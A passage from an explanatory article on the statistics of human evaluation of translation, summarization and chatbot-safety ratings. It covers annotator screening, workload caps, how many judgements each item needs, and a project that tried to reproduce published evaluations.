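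"Dynamic" refers to how the organizers allocate judgements. In 2025 they used automatic scores to choose which systems people would judge. In 2026 they planned to include nearly all systems but sample the weaker ones less and less. This makes the ranking more precise at the top, where systems are close together. However, annotators no longer judge every system on the same documents, so differences in their severity may not cancel completely. Zouhar and Kocmi, whose software WMT chose for 2026, warn that when the software assigns work at random, a pessimistic annotator can see one system more often than others. With dynamic sampling, a system that scores low early by chance could also receive fewer later judgements to correct its score.

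### Stable rankings that share a bias

If one very consistent person judged everything, a study would produce a highly stable ranking, but it would reflect only that person's judgements. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a design that reduces variation between repeats may also move the result away from the true order.

Their simulations could not detect a bias shared by the whole pool, because every repeat used the same pool. In the example with seven annotators and 180 documents, repeating the study with the same seven people and new documents would suggest a standard error of 0.12, but the true figure for translators in general is 0.17. *STABLEVAL* (2026) defines stability by how little a ranking changes when it is calculated from only some of the annotators. This measure would detect a ranking that depends on one or two people, but it would miss a taste that the whole pool shares.

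Training can create such a shared taste by bringing annotators' judgements closer together. This makes the ranking more stable, but the annotators may all have learned the same debatable rule. The scores of the three Egyptian Arabic annotators at WMT25 had a correlation of 0.96, and the systems' average scores ran from 0.9 to 77. Many systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of the Egyptian dialect, and the annotators probably treated this as a near-total failure. That reading of the task is defensible, but three other annotators might have deducted 30 points, agreed with each other just as well, and produced a different ranking.

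Kocmi and colleagues report that a translation researcher re-annotated 40 documents from nine sources after four annotators from Toloka had judged the English–Serbian translations. The Toloka annotators had left some obviously wrong words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. They had also marked whole segments as errors for being in the Latin alphabet. The task called for Cyrillic, but Serbian readers use both alphabets, and the scores for such segments ranged from 10 to 90.

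Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed ahead of the human translation in both evaluations, but the order changed lower down. UvA-MT, whose output was almost entirely in Latin script, officially scored 76 to Claude 4's 90, although the researcher found the two comparable. One person's judgements cannot establish which ranking is right, but they suggest that UvA-MT's place depended heavily on how four annotators treated its use of the wrong script.

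## Crowd workers: a screened group of twelve or several hundred strangers

Few people have the skills to judge professional translation, but researchers who evaluate English summaries or chatbot answers can hire hundreds of people through a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The number of annotators depends mostly on whom the researchers let in and how much work they allow each person to do. One study published in 2023 tested 200 workers and kept 12, while another from the same year used 377 and limited each to 20 judgements.

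### From 200 workers to 12

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) looked for a dependable group of Mechanical Turk workers to judge summaries. They admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, then put 200 of them through two tests.

In the qualification task, workers read explanations of six qualities, such as grammar, faithfulness to the article and coverage of its main points. They then rated three summaries yes or no on each quality, and the researchers compared the answers with their own. One summary came with an attention check, an instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

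The workers who did best moved on to an endurance task that took about an hour. They rated 40 summaries from 1 to 10 on how well each captured the article's important points. Anyone who finished qualified, whatever their ratings. Twelve workers finished, and one of them usually submitted scores in less time than it takes to read the article.

| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Began the qualification task | 200 |
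| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Matched the researchers' answers closely enough | 26 |
| Began the endurance task | 19 |
| Finished it | 12 |
| Finished the final evaluation | 8 |

In the final evaluation, a fully crossed study, eight workers compared four summaries of each of 30 articles with a reference summary. The researchers gave the same task to eight workers from CloudResearch, a service that supplies vetted workers, and to 276 Mechanical Turk workers who had met only the basic requirements.

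They also tried to rescue the 276 workers' data with MACE, a statistical model that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers.

| Group | Annotators | Judgements per summary | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened workers | 8 | 8 | 0.53 |
| CloudResearch workers | 8 | 8 | 0.51 |
| Unscreened workers, after MACE | 53 | 2.4 | 0.38 |
| Unscreened workers | 276 | 20 | 0.08 |

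A stricter MACE threshold raised alpha to 0.75, but left only 21 workers and no judgements at all for 12 of the 30 articles.

The screened workers also agreed with each other more than experts did. On the endurance task, the workers' alpha was 0.40 and that of three researchers in the field was 0.20, according to an earlier version of the paper by Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2022). Three people are too few to represent experts in general, but the result suggests that experts without shared training can disagree a great deal about which points matter.

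The two tests cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. In the final evaluation, one full set of judgements cost $27 from a screened worker and $175 with MACE, which filters judgements after they are collected and discards most of the work the researchers have paid for. The $27 seems to leave out recruitment. Spreading the $514 over the eight workers who finished raises it to about $91, which is still about half the cost with MACE. Researchers can also hire the same workers again.

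### Agreement on the wrong answer

The researchers compared the screened workers' scores with expert judgements on 50 questions from the final evaluation to find out whether the workers were right as well as consistent. The correlation with the experts was 0.03 for the screened workers, 0.08 for the CloudResearch workers and 0.10 for the MACE group. It was 0.83 for OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

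The 95% confidence interval for the screened workers ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the comparison cannot show whether they agreed with the experts. But the screened and CloudResearch groups correlated significantly with each other, so they may have shared an interpretation of the task that differed from the experts'. The 2022 version warns that a systematic bias can lead annotators to agree on incorrect answers, and the published paper suggests adding a correctness check to the screening.

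Screening can also remove people who are careful but have different priorities. In a hypothetical study, 30% of careful readers want a summary to include background that the researchers consider unimportant. Three test questions depend on this, and workers pass if they miss at most one. If these readers match the researchers' answer 40% of the time and everyone else matches it 90% of the time, 35% of them pass, compared with 97% of the others. Their share falls from 30% of readers to 13% of annotators. Agreement rises and the results look more precise, but they now mostly reflect the preferences of people who think like the researchers. This is a bigger problem when the researchers want to measure disagreement, as they often do with safety ratings.

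The attention check carries less of this risk because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a summary. It also accounted for much of the improvement in agreement, as excluding the 62 workers who failed it raised the average alpha in the qualification task from 0.25 to 0.41.

### A cap of 20 judgements

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, studied what people notice when they compare chatbot answers. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, while others contained deliberate factual errors, misspellings or bad grammar, and every kind came in a long and a short form. Workers saw two answers to the same question side by side and chose the better one or called a tie. Showing every pair in both orders took 12 × 11 × 40 = 5,280 comparisons.

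The workers needed a good record on Mechanical Turk but did not have to pass a test. Each could do at most 20 comparisons. The 377 who took part averaged 14 each, giving about one judgement per comparison. Separately, 20 experts with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged 10 comparisons each.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a higher number means more wins.

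| Version of the answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |

The crowd rated long answers full of errors above short correct ones. The ratings imply that, in a comparison of the two long versions, the correct one would get 59% of the crowd's votes and 83% of the experts', counting a tie as half a vote. The expert figures are much less certain because they come from only about 33 comparisons per version.

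The cap kept each worker to at most 0.4% of the judgements, so a few busy workers can't explain the crowd's tolerance of errors, though they could in a study with eight annotators. That tolerance must have been common among workers of this kind.

But the study can't show why. Some workers may have valued detail over accuracy, and others may not have read the answers. Fourteen comparisons are too few to tell which applies to a given person, and one judgement per comparison is too few to measure agreement within the crowd. Agreement between the crowd and the experts was very low (kappa 0.08), but that figure doesn't separate carelessness from real differences in priorities.

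Wu and Aji's evidence suggests that untested crowd workers are poor at checking facts. Even when asked about accuracy alone, the workers rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as high as short correct ones (963). One of the paper's section headings, "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!", goes further than this evidence supports.

In the thorough screening that Zhang, Mille and colleagues used, 6% of workers passed. At that rate, finding 377 qualified workers would mean testing about 6,300 people at a cost of $16,000. A study that can't afford this could still combine an attention check with a cap.

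### When a few workers do most of the work

Without a cap on how much each worker can do, crowdsourced work tends to be divided very unevenly. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the work in each of three large sets of crowdsourced image annotations. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a project that labelled Icelandic blog comments, 170 annotators made an average of 114 judgements each, but the median was 27.5, so the busier half made at least 88% of the judgements.

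A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If N is the total number of judgements and n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers made by each annotator, then

effective number of annotators = N² / (n₁² + n₂² + …)

This is the number of annotators with equal workloads that would give the same uncertainty from differences in taste. The table applies it to 100 annotators who make 1,000 judgements of each system. The last column shows the part of the standard error that comes from annotators' preferences, using the system-by-annotator variance of 0.05 from the earlier examples.

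| Workloads | Effective number | Standard error from annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone makes 10 judgements | 100 | 0.03 |
| 20 people make 45 each; 80 share the other 100 | 25 | 0.06 |
| One makes 300, four make 100 each, 15 share 200; 80 share the other 100 | 7.5 | 0.12 |

A paper could truthfully report "100 annotators" in all three cases. The busiest 20 people do 90% of the work in both of the last two, so reporting that share wouldn't distinguish them. Readers also need to know how much the busiest few did.

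If each worker can make at most c of the N judgements, the effective number of annotators is at least N / c. Wu and Aji's study had 5,280 judgements and a cap of 20 per worker, so its effective number was at least 5,280 / 20 = 264, however unevenly the 377 workers shared the comparisons.

A cap on how much each worker can annotate may stop the best annotators just as they become practised. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 145 workers passed a test and marked the names of diseases. The 23 who annotated more than 100 abstracts each were slightly more accurate than average, scoring 0.79 against 0.76. But the workers who do the most aren't always good. In *Crowdsourcing Airway Annotations in Chest Computed Tomography Images* (2020), 577 workers produced between 1 and 2,313 results each, and a few of the busiest tended to submit more invalid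 results than valid ones.

### Crowd workers against experts

Researchers have argued since at least 2010 about whether crowd workers can replace experts in judging summaries. Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, repeated part of an expert evaluation on Mechanical Turk, with eight systems, 44 topics and two workers per summary. One system was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent news article. The experts ranked it sixth for overall quality, while the workers ranked it narrowly first. Both groups thought it was the best written, so the workers probably gave more weight to readability than to content.

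The comparison between experts and crowd workers is less clear than it looks because the two groups judged under different conditions. Each expert scored every system on a topic, so a harsh or lenient expert affected all the systems equally. Each worker judged only about five summaries, whichever they picked up, so some systems could get harsher judges than others. The workers also saw two reference summaries instead of the source articles. They were told that their work could be rejected if their scores deviated from other workers' averages, which encouraged them to guess how others would score.

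Gillick and Liu calculated that differences between judges explained 44% of the variation in the workers' scores, compared with 28% for the experts. But when each person judges so few summaries, fitting a separate average for each one also fits a lot of noise. With 100 workers and 352 summaries, differences between judges would appear to explain about 28% of the variation even if the scores were purely random.

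Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2020), in *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization*, got better results from screened workers. They collected 24 ratings for each of 50 summaries of customer forum posts. The workers had passed a language test and a second test on telling very good summaries from very bad ones. Such clear-cut examples screen out careless workers with less risk of excluding people with minority tastes. The workers' average ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.73 for overall quality and 0.83 for coherence.

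The "experts" were two master's students in linguistics. A follow-up paper, *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization* (Iskender, Polzehl and Möller, 2021), reports that they agreed poorly on overall quality at first, with a kappa of 0.23, but reached 0.64 after meeting to discuss their disagreements. The discussion may well have improved their ratings, but the higher kappa does not show that two other experts would reach the same view.

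The follow-up recommends about ten workers per summary. With three workers, the correlation with an earlier crowd evaluation ranged from 0.2 to 0.75 depending on which three ratings the researchers drew. Two random sets of 12 ratings correlated at 0.87 on average for overall quality, but both sets came from the same 46 people, so this doesn't show how well a new crowd would agree with them. The recommendation is for scoring single summaries, so it doesn't conflict with using one judgement per summary to compare systems.

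The table of experiments in that paper gives both the number of evaluators per item and the total. Even so, Iskender and colleagues criticize Gillick and Liu for not reporting the number of workers per summary. Gillick and Liu did report that number but omitted the total, which was up to about 140 according to their figures.

Whether experts are the right standard depends on who will use the system. Iskender and colleagues argue that ordinary readers should judge summaries written for ordinary readers. On that view, the workers who liked Gillick and Liu's readable baseline were not necessarily wrong. The argument is weaker for factual errors, because readers don't want false statements even when they fail to notice them.

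### Workers who ask a language model

Some crowd workers now get their answers from a language model, which makes their judgements less independent. In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had Mechanical Turk workers summarize research abstracts and estimated that 33–46% used a language model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey with open-ended questions in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of language model use, such as pasted text. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. All of these participants had approval rates above 98%, so a high approval rate is no longer much of a safeguard. Ordinary attention checks aren't either, because language models pass them easily.

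The researchers could not tell for certain who had used a model. Both studies also asked people to write text. Workers who only click on the better answer have less to gain from a model, though nobody seems to have measured how many use one.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers, most commonly to evaluate model output. Of these, 44 had noticed answers that came from a language model. The true figure is probably higher, because many cases are hard to spot.

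Copying undermines the main advantage of a large crowd. If 30% of 377 workers with equal workloads copy their choices from the same model, that model's preferences get 30% of the weight. Assuming those preferences are as distinctive as a typical person's, the effective number of annotators falls from 377 to 11. If only 10% copy, it falls to 81.

Screening for agreement could make this worse, because workers who copy the same model agree with each other. They may also match the researchers' answers. GPT-4 correlated so well with the experts in the recruitment study that a worker who had copied from it might have looked like an excellent annotator.

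Preventing crowd workers from using models can also make their work worse. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, data quality fell. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found that summaries contained fewer essential keywords when researchers asked workers not to use a model.

Software that detects machine-written text doesn't help with ratings and multiple-choice labels. For these, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose having a language model answer the same questions, then measuring whether workers still agree with each other on questions where the model gave the same answer. Workers who read the items should share some information that the model's answer doesn't capture, while those who copy the model should not. This check was more robust than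 the alternatives in tests with simulated cheats. But it needs several workers to answer the same questions, so a study with one judgement per item can use it only if it includes some overlap.

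## Safety ratings: when each item needs many judgements

Researchers lose nothing by removing careless clicks or answers copied from a language model, but removing sincere disagreement discards useful information, at least for questions about safety. If a third of people find a chatbot's reply offensive, the company behind the chatbot needs to know, and a merged label of "safe" would hide it.

In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), similar numbers of annotators chose "safe" and "unsafe" for about a quarter of the chatbot conversations. A small group of annotators can easily miss such a split. When opinion is evenly divided, three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time. When 60% of people think a reply is safe, the majority of three annotators will call it unsafe 35% of the time, and the majority of five 32% of the time. Reducing that error rate to about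 2% takes around 100 annotators.

Some of the disagreement is noise, though. In the same study, 19 people judged some conversations twice and sometimes contradicted their earlier answers. To find out how much of a split vote comes from this kind of inconsistency, researchers have to ask the same people again, because adding annotators would not show this.

### Three datasets

Few public datasets have many judgements per item and also record who made them, so researchers who study this question repeatedly use the same three.

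| | DICES-350 | Stanford toxicity data | D3code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 350 conversations | 107,620 comments | 4,554 comments |
| Annotators | 123 | 17,280 | 4,309 |
| Judgements per item | 123 | 5 | At least 24 |
| Items per annotator | 350 | About 31 on average | About 40 |
| Allocation | Fully crossed | Batches of 20 | At least 3 annotators from each of 8 regions |

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each annotator answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, such as whether it was harmful or biased, and a single "yes" counted as rating the reply unsafe. At the median pace of two minutes per conversation, each annotator's work took almost 12 hours in total. The researchers dropped 19 annotators for reasons such as working suspiciously fast. The other 104 rated 33% of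 replies unsafe and were unsure about 6%.

The researchers wanted so many judgements because they planned to compare groups of people. They recruited across three age groups and four ethnic groups, and had everyone judge the same conversations so that differences between groups could not come from different material. In the final data, the 104 people are split among five ethnic groups with only 13 to 25 members each. If a third of a group's wider population would call a given reply unsafe, the estimate of that share has a standard error of 9 percentage points with 25 people and 13 percentage points with 13 people.

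A safety expert also labelled every conversation, and the majority of annotators disagreed with the expert on 34% of them. In most of these cases the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". Adding annotators would give a more precise estimate of the majority opinion, but it would not settle whether the expert or the public should decide.

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected the Stanford toxicity data for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They had Mechanical Turk workers rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan in surveys of 20 comments each. Five judgements of every comment would take 26,905 completed surveys, so many of the 17,280 annotators must have completed more than one.

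They chose five judgements per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. For 78% of the comments, the share of annotators who found the comment toxic was within 10% of its final value after five ratings. This is limited evidence that five ratings are enough, because those five are half of the ten behind the final value, and even ten people give only a rough estimate.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers the widest range of people, with annotators from 21 countries. More than 500 annotators from each of eight regions, such as Latin America and Western Europe, rated how offensive English comments were. That is plenty for comparing the regions' average ratings, but only three people from each region rated each comment, too few to show how people in that region see the comment.

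All three teams chose contentious material. Half of the D3code comments, for instance, came from the range where earlier annotators had disagreed most. The datasets are useful for studying disagreement, but they contain more of it than a random sample of comments or conversations would.

### More items or more judgements per item

A study with N items and K judgements per item collects N × K judgements. If it collects 1,000 judgements, it could have one for each of 1,000 items or 100 for each of ten items.

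Two groups of simulations have examined this choice for a kind of comparison not covered in earlier sections. The systems themselves label the items, for example by rating comments for toxicity, and the researcher checks which system's labels are closer to the human labels.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted statistical distributions to real ratings. They generated artificial human ratings and model A's ratings from the same distribution, so A imitated the human annotators perfectly. Model B's ratings came from a slightly distorted version. Each model also gave K answers per item, as a language model might when run repeatedly. Since B is worse, a low p-value means the design is good at detecting the difference.

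The researchers compared models by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the human mean. On this metric, with a fixed budget, as many as 100 judgements per item could give lower p-values than a smaller number, and five to ten were often too few.

Suppose that individual answers from both people and models scatter around an item's average with a standard deviation of 1 point. Model A's average is right for every item, while model B's is 0.3 points too high or too low. The budget is 1,000 human judgements.

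| Judgements per item | Items | Measured error of A | Measured error of B | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.077 | 0.038 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.189 | 0.051 | 3.7 |

With one judgement per item, even the perfect model appears to be off by more than a point, because the researcher is comparing one random answer with another. This noise obscures model B's real error. Adding items does not remove the noise, because absolute errors are never negative and so cannot cancel out.

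The example depends on model B being equally wrong about every item. If model B fails only on medical questions, a ten-item test may well contain none.

Homan and colleagues conclude that a test set of 1,000 items needs at least 25 annotators per item if it uses mean absolute error. Their simulation treats every judgement as independent, which they say is valid when each annotator judges at most one item. The 25,000 judgements would therefore come from 25,000 people, not from 25 people who each judge every item. The spread of 100 people's simulated answers to an item is also an assumption, because the two datasets in their main experiments have only five judgements per item.

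In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the method to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 judgements and values of K from 1 to 500. One of their measures was accuracy, or how often the model's most common label matches the annotators' most common label. Another was total variation, which compares the whole distribution of labels. If 30% of people and 50% of the model's answers say "unsafe", total variation depends only on the gap between those two percentages.

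The table shows the smallest budget at which the p-value fell to 0.05 and the K that gave the lowest p-value at that budget. Model B's answers contained 30% noise.

| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: budget | Total variation: best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

According to the paper's abstract, the smallest sufficient budget almost always had a K above 10. But in 7 of the 20 combinations of real dataset and measure, the best K was 1 or 2. The best K also depends on how reliability is defined. For total variation on DICES, 80 judgements per item gave the lowest p-value, but 7 gave the narrowest confidence interval.

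Accuracy becomes a worse measure for comparing models when K is high, partly because a majority vote hides a model's noise. If model B answers "toxic" 60% of the time when it should do so 80% of the time, its most common answer over many runs is still "toxic", and it looks as good as model A. The other reason is that a high K leaves few items when the total number of judgements is fixed. In simulations with 2,500 judgements, model A came out ahead 86% of the time with one judgement per item, but only 23% of the time with 250 judgements of each of ten items. Most of the other results in the ten-item case must have been ties, since the worse model should not win more often than the better one.

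The budgets for total variation also allow very few items. On DICES, 500 judgements at 80 per item cover about six conversations. That can be enough in a simulation, where the same kind of noise affects every item, but a real safety test with six conversations would leave out most of the subjects people discuss with chatbots.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant. Either 1,000 people each try one meal, or 20 people try the same 50 meals. Both plans produce 1,000 judgements, but the first uses 50 times as many people, so the comparison changes both K and the number of annotators. The simulations instead assume a new person for every judgement in both cases.

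### Following annotators from item to item

Real annotators judge many items, and their habits come with them. In May 2026, Pandita and colleagues replaced the invented distributions with judgements drawn from the three datasets, which allowed them to keep track of who had made each one. They compared three ways of drawing the judgements:

- **Crossed resampling** draws a set of items and one set of K annotators, then uses those annotators' judgements of all the items. It imitates a fully crossed study.
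- **Item-by-item resampling** draws the items, then draws K annotators separately for each one from the people who judged it. An annotator's habits affect only the few items for which that person comes up.
- **Batch resampling** draws batches, then items within each batch, then K annotators who judge all the items drawn from that batch. It imitates a block design.

The researchers sampled with replacement, so the same person or item could appear more than once. They used one set of human judgements as the standard and another, on the same items, as model A's answers. Model B was like model A, except that a fraction of its answers, 30% in the main results, were changed at random. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each design and compared the gap between the models with the gaps they got after mixing the two models' answers.

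| Dataset and measure | Item-by-item resampling | Resampling that follows annotators |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 judgements, K = 40, p = 0.019 | 5,000 judgements, K = 40, p = 0.045 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 judgements, K = 40, p = 0.020 | 1,000 judgements, K = 100, p = 0.032 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 judgements, K = 1 | 2,500 judgements, K = 1 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 judgements, K = 9 | 1,000 judgements, K = 20 |

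The last column shows crossed resampling for DICES and batch resampling for the toxicity data. The budgets are again the smallest that gave a p-value below 0.05.

Crossed resampling, which follows annotators, made the same data look less conclusive than item-by-item resampling did on every measure that gave a result with both methods. The difference was larger when model B's answers had less noise (20%). At that noise level, accuracy on DICES needed 25,000 judgements to reach significance with item-by-item resampling, and did not reach it with crossed resampling even with 50,000.

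The number of annotators probably explains much of this. At 5,000 judgements and a K of 40, the DICES simulations cover 125 conversations. Crossed resampling has at most 40 annotators judge all of them, while item-by-item resampling uses nearly all 123 annotators. The difference is greater for the toxicity data. When K is 1, a budget of 500 judgements draws on almost 500 people under item-by-item resampling, but only about 25 under batch resampling, where each person judges 20 comments. Raising the budget to 2,500 increases the number under batch resampling to about 125.

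This also helps explain why the best K for mean absolute error on DICES rose from 40 to 100. In a fully crossed study, the only way to add people is to have more of them judge every item. In a study with batches, adding batches also adds people, and the best K for accuracy on the toxicity data stayed at 1. Pandita and colleagues recommend that dataset builders consider having more annotators judge each item, but their results for accuracy on the toxicity data suggest adding batches instead.

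The fivefold increase in the budget is approximate. The researchers tested only 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 judgements, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. Part of it may also come from the resampling method. Drawing 20 comments with replacement from a batch of 20 gives only about 13 different comments on average, whereas item-by-item resampling draws from the whole dataset and rarely repeats a comment.

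The toxicity results for high values of K are especially doubtful. Only five people judged each comment, so a simulated study with 20 judgements per comment repeats each real judgement about four times. When the researchers cut DICES to five annotators, its results resembled those for the toxicity data. The pattern may therefore be due more to how many annotators a dataset has than to toxicity or safety.

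### Matching K to what the study has to estimate

These studies aim to measure something different from the summarization and translation studies, which is why their results seem to contradict the finding that one judgement per item is best.

| Target | Judgements per item |
|---|---|
| Difference between two systems' average scores | Usually 1, with the budget spread over more items |
| A score for each item | Often around 10, depending on how well single judgements agree |
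| The share of people who hold each view of an item | About 20 for a rough picture, 100 or more for a precise one |
| Average disagreement over a whole set of items | 2 |

When a study compares averages, judging new items helps more than collecting repeat judgements of the same items. This is the advantage of nested designs, but the study still needs enough annotators.

#### Scores for single items

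Averaging over items does not help if each item needs its own score. In that case, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of judgements:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between two people's judgements of the same items, and ρₖ is the correlation between the average scores from two separate groups of k people. The formula follows from splitting the variance of a judgement into variance from real differences between items and variance from error. Averaging k independent judgements divides the error variance by k and does not change the variance from real differences.

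Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, used the formula to plan a study in which people rated how creative language models' drawings were. In an earlier collection of human drawings, ρ₁ was 0.39 and the typical drawing had eight ratings. The reliability of the average was therefore

8 × 0.39 / (1 + 7 × 0.39) = 3.12 / 3.73 = 0.84

Reliability depends heavily on ρ₁, and each further judgement adds less than the one before:

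| Judgements per item | Reliability if ρ₁ = 0.39 | Reliability if ρ₁ = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A researcher has to estimate ρ₁ before collecting the data. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender ran a pilot with 30 drawings, which gave an estimate of 0.33 for creativity. They wanted a reliability of at least 0.75, which would take seven ratings per drawing if ρ₁ were 0.33. But the pilot was small, so they planned for the lower end of its confidence interval, 0.21, and collected 12 ratings per drawing.

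The 12 ratings together had a reliability of 0.80, which implies a single-rating reliability of only about 0.25. With seven ratings, reliability would have been around 0.70, below the study's target.

Even with a reliability of 0.84, the typical error in an item's score is 44% as large as the typical difference between an item and the average item. Scores this accurate can separate very creative drawings from dull ones, but they can't rank drawings that are close together. Reliability also depends on which items are in the study. Adding some obviously terrible drawings increases the real differences between items and so raises reliability, even though annotators judge the original drawings no more accurately.

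The 12 ratings per drawing were useful because Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender also trained an automatic scorer on the scores of individual drawings. If they had only wanted to rank the 14 models, it would have been more efficient to collect one rating each for more drawings.

#### The spread of opinion

Even a reliable average may not show that annotators are split. On a scale from 1 to 5, an item averages 3 if every annotator gives it a 3, but also if half give it a 1 and half give it a 5.

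*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined how many annotators it takes to measure polarization, or how far opinions about an item split into opposing camps. The estimates improved quickly up to about 20 annotators per item and only slightly after that. Twenty annotators are enough to distinguish an even split from near-agreement. But with 20 annotators, a share of 30% has a standard error of about 10 points, so distinguishing 30% from 40% takes about 100 annotators.

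Measuring only how much people disagree across a whole set of items takes far fewer judgements per item. With two judgements per item, a researcher can see how often two random people disagree. If they disagree on 40% of items, 500 items are enough to estimate that rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, provided that many different pairs of people judge them.

Collecting a few labels for every item may also be more useful than collecting many labels for only some items. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), the task was to predict how a whole panel would label each item from only some of the panel's labels. On one collection of conversations labelled for emotion, the first label reduced the prediction error, measured as log loss, by 0.58 and the second by 0.22. Spreading a fixed number of labels over all the items beat concentrating them on fewer items in all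 15 settings tested.

Even a test of how well models predict the spread of opinion does not always need a high K. Suppose 30% of people consider a reply unsafe. One model predicts a 30% probability of "unsafe", while another always predicts 0%. The researcher codes each human label as 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and compares it with the model's probability.

| Measure | Model that gives 30% | Model that gives 0% |
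|---|---|---|
| Average absolute difference, one label per item | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Average squared difference, one label per item | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Absolute difference from the true share | 0 | 0.30 |

With one label per item, the absolute difference favours the model that ignores the minority, and more items would only make this wrong result more certain. The squared difference, known as the Brier score, favours the right model whatever K is, so a researcher who uses it can spend the budget on more items. This works only if the models give probabilities, and the annotators still have to be numerous and varied enough to represent the population.

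Comparisons between groups of people depend more on the number of annotators than on K, the number of judgements per item. Kumar and colleagues had only five judgements per comment, but could still estimate that the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ annotators as for others, with other characteristics held constant. Suppose the rate at which people say "toxic" varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average for a group of 25 people then has a standard error of at least 4 points, however many comments they judge. With 1,000 people who each judge 20 comments, the standard error is less than 1 point.

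## An attempt to repeat 116 published evaluations

Most estimates so far of how much a result would change with other annotators come from simulations or from resampling one study's judgements. The direct way to find out is to repeat a published evaluation with new annotators. ReproHum, a British-funded project with about 20 partner universities and companies, set out to do this. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how hard it was to find evaluations that another lab could repeat.

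### From 177 papers to 15

The team searched one leading conference and one journal for papers from 2018 to 2022 with the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They excluded 61 of the 177 papers they found. Some only discussed human evaluation, and others reported evaluations that followed people over time, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have cost more than about $2,000 in annotator payments.

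| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 177 |
| Suitable for repeating | 116 |
| Author replied | 45 |
| Author supplied enough to continue | 20 |
| All the properties the team needed were clear | 15 |

Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers (at most five) gave enough public information for another lab to repeat the evaluation. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers, the type of participant in 37 and the number of judgements in 15. The team accepted rough estimates of the number of judgements, so 15 is a lenient count. Very few papers explained how systems, datasets, items and participants were related, which another lab needs to know to decide how many people to hire and what to give each of them.

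The team then wrote to every paper's authors and got replies for 39% of the 116 papers. Of the 45 authors who replied, 16 could not send the outputs or the interface, and eight stopped answering. The most common reason for missing material was that the author had been a graduate student who had since left, and nobody had kept the files. Some companies would not release their files.

The 20 papers that remained contained 28 experiments. The team had to ask further questions about all but two of these, usually over several rounds, and for eight they never got all the answers. The missing details included the number of participants and, in some cases, the set of outputs that people had judged. The team obtained full descriptions of 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116 papers. This percentage measures what an outside lab can obtain, and some of the 71 authors who never replied may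 have had complete records.

### Flaws and a change of plan

The ReproHum team wanted to find out what makes an evaluation repeatable, and planned to test three factors: the number of annotators, the difficulty of the task, and the annotators' training or expertise. Each of the 28 experiments had between 2 and 233 annotators, and 14 had five or fewer. The team planned to compare these small groups with larger ones.

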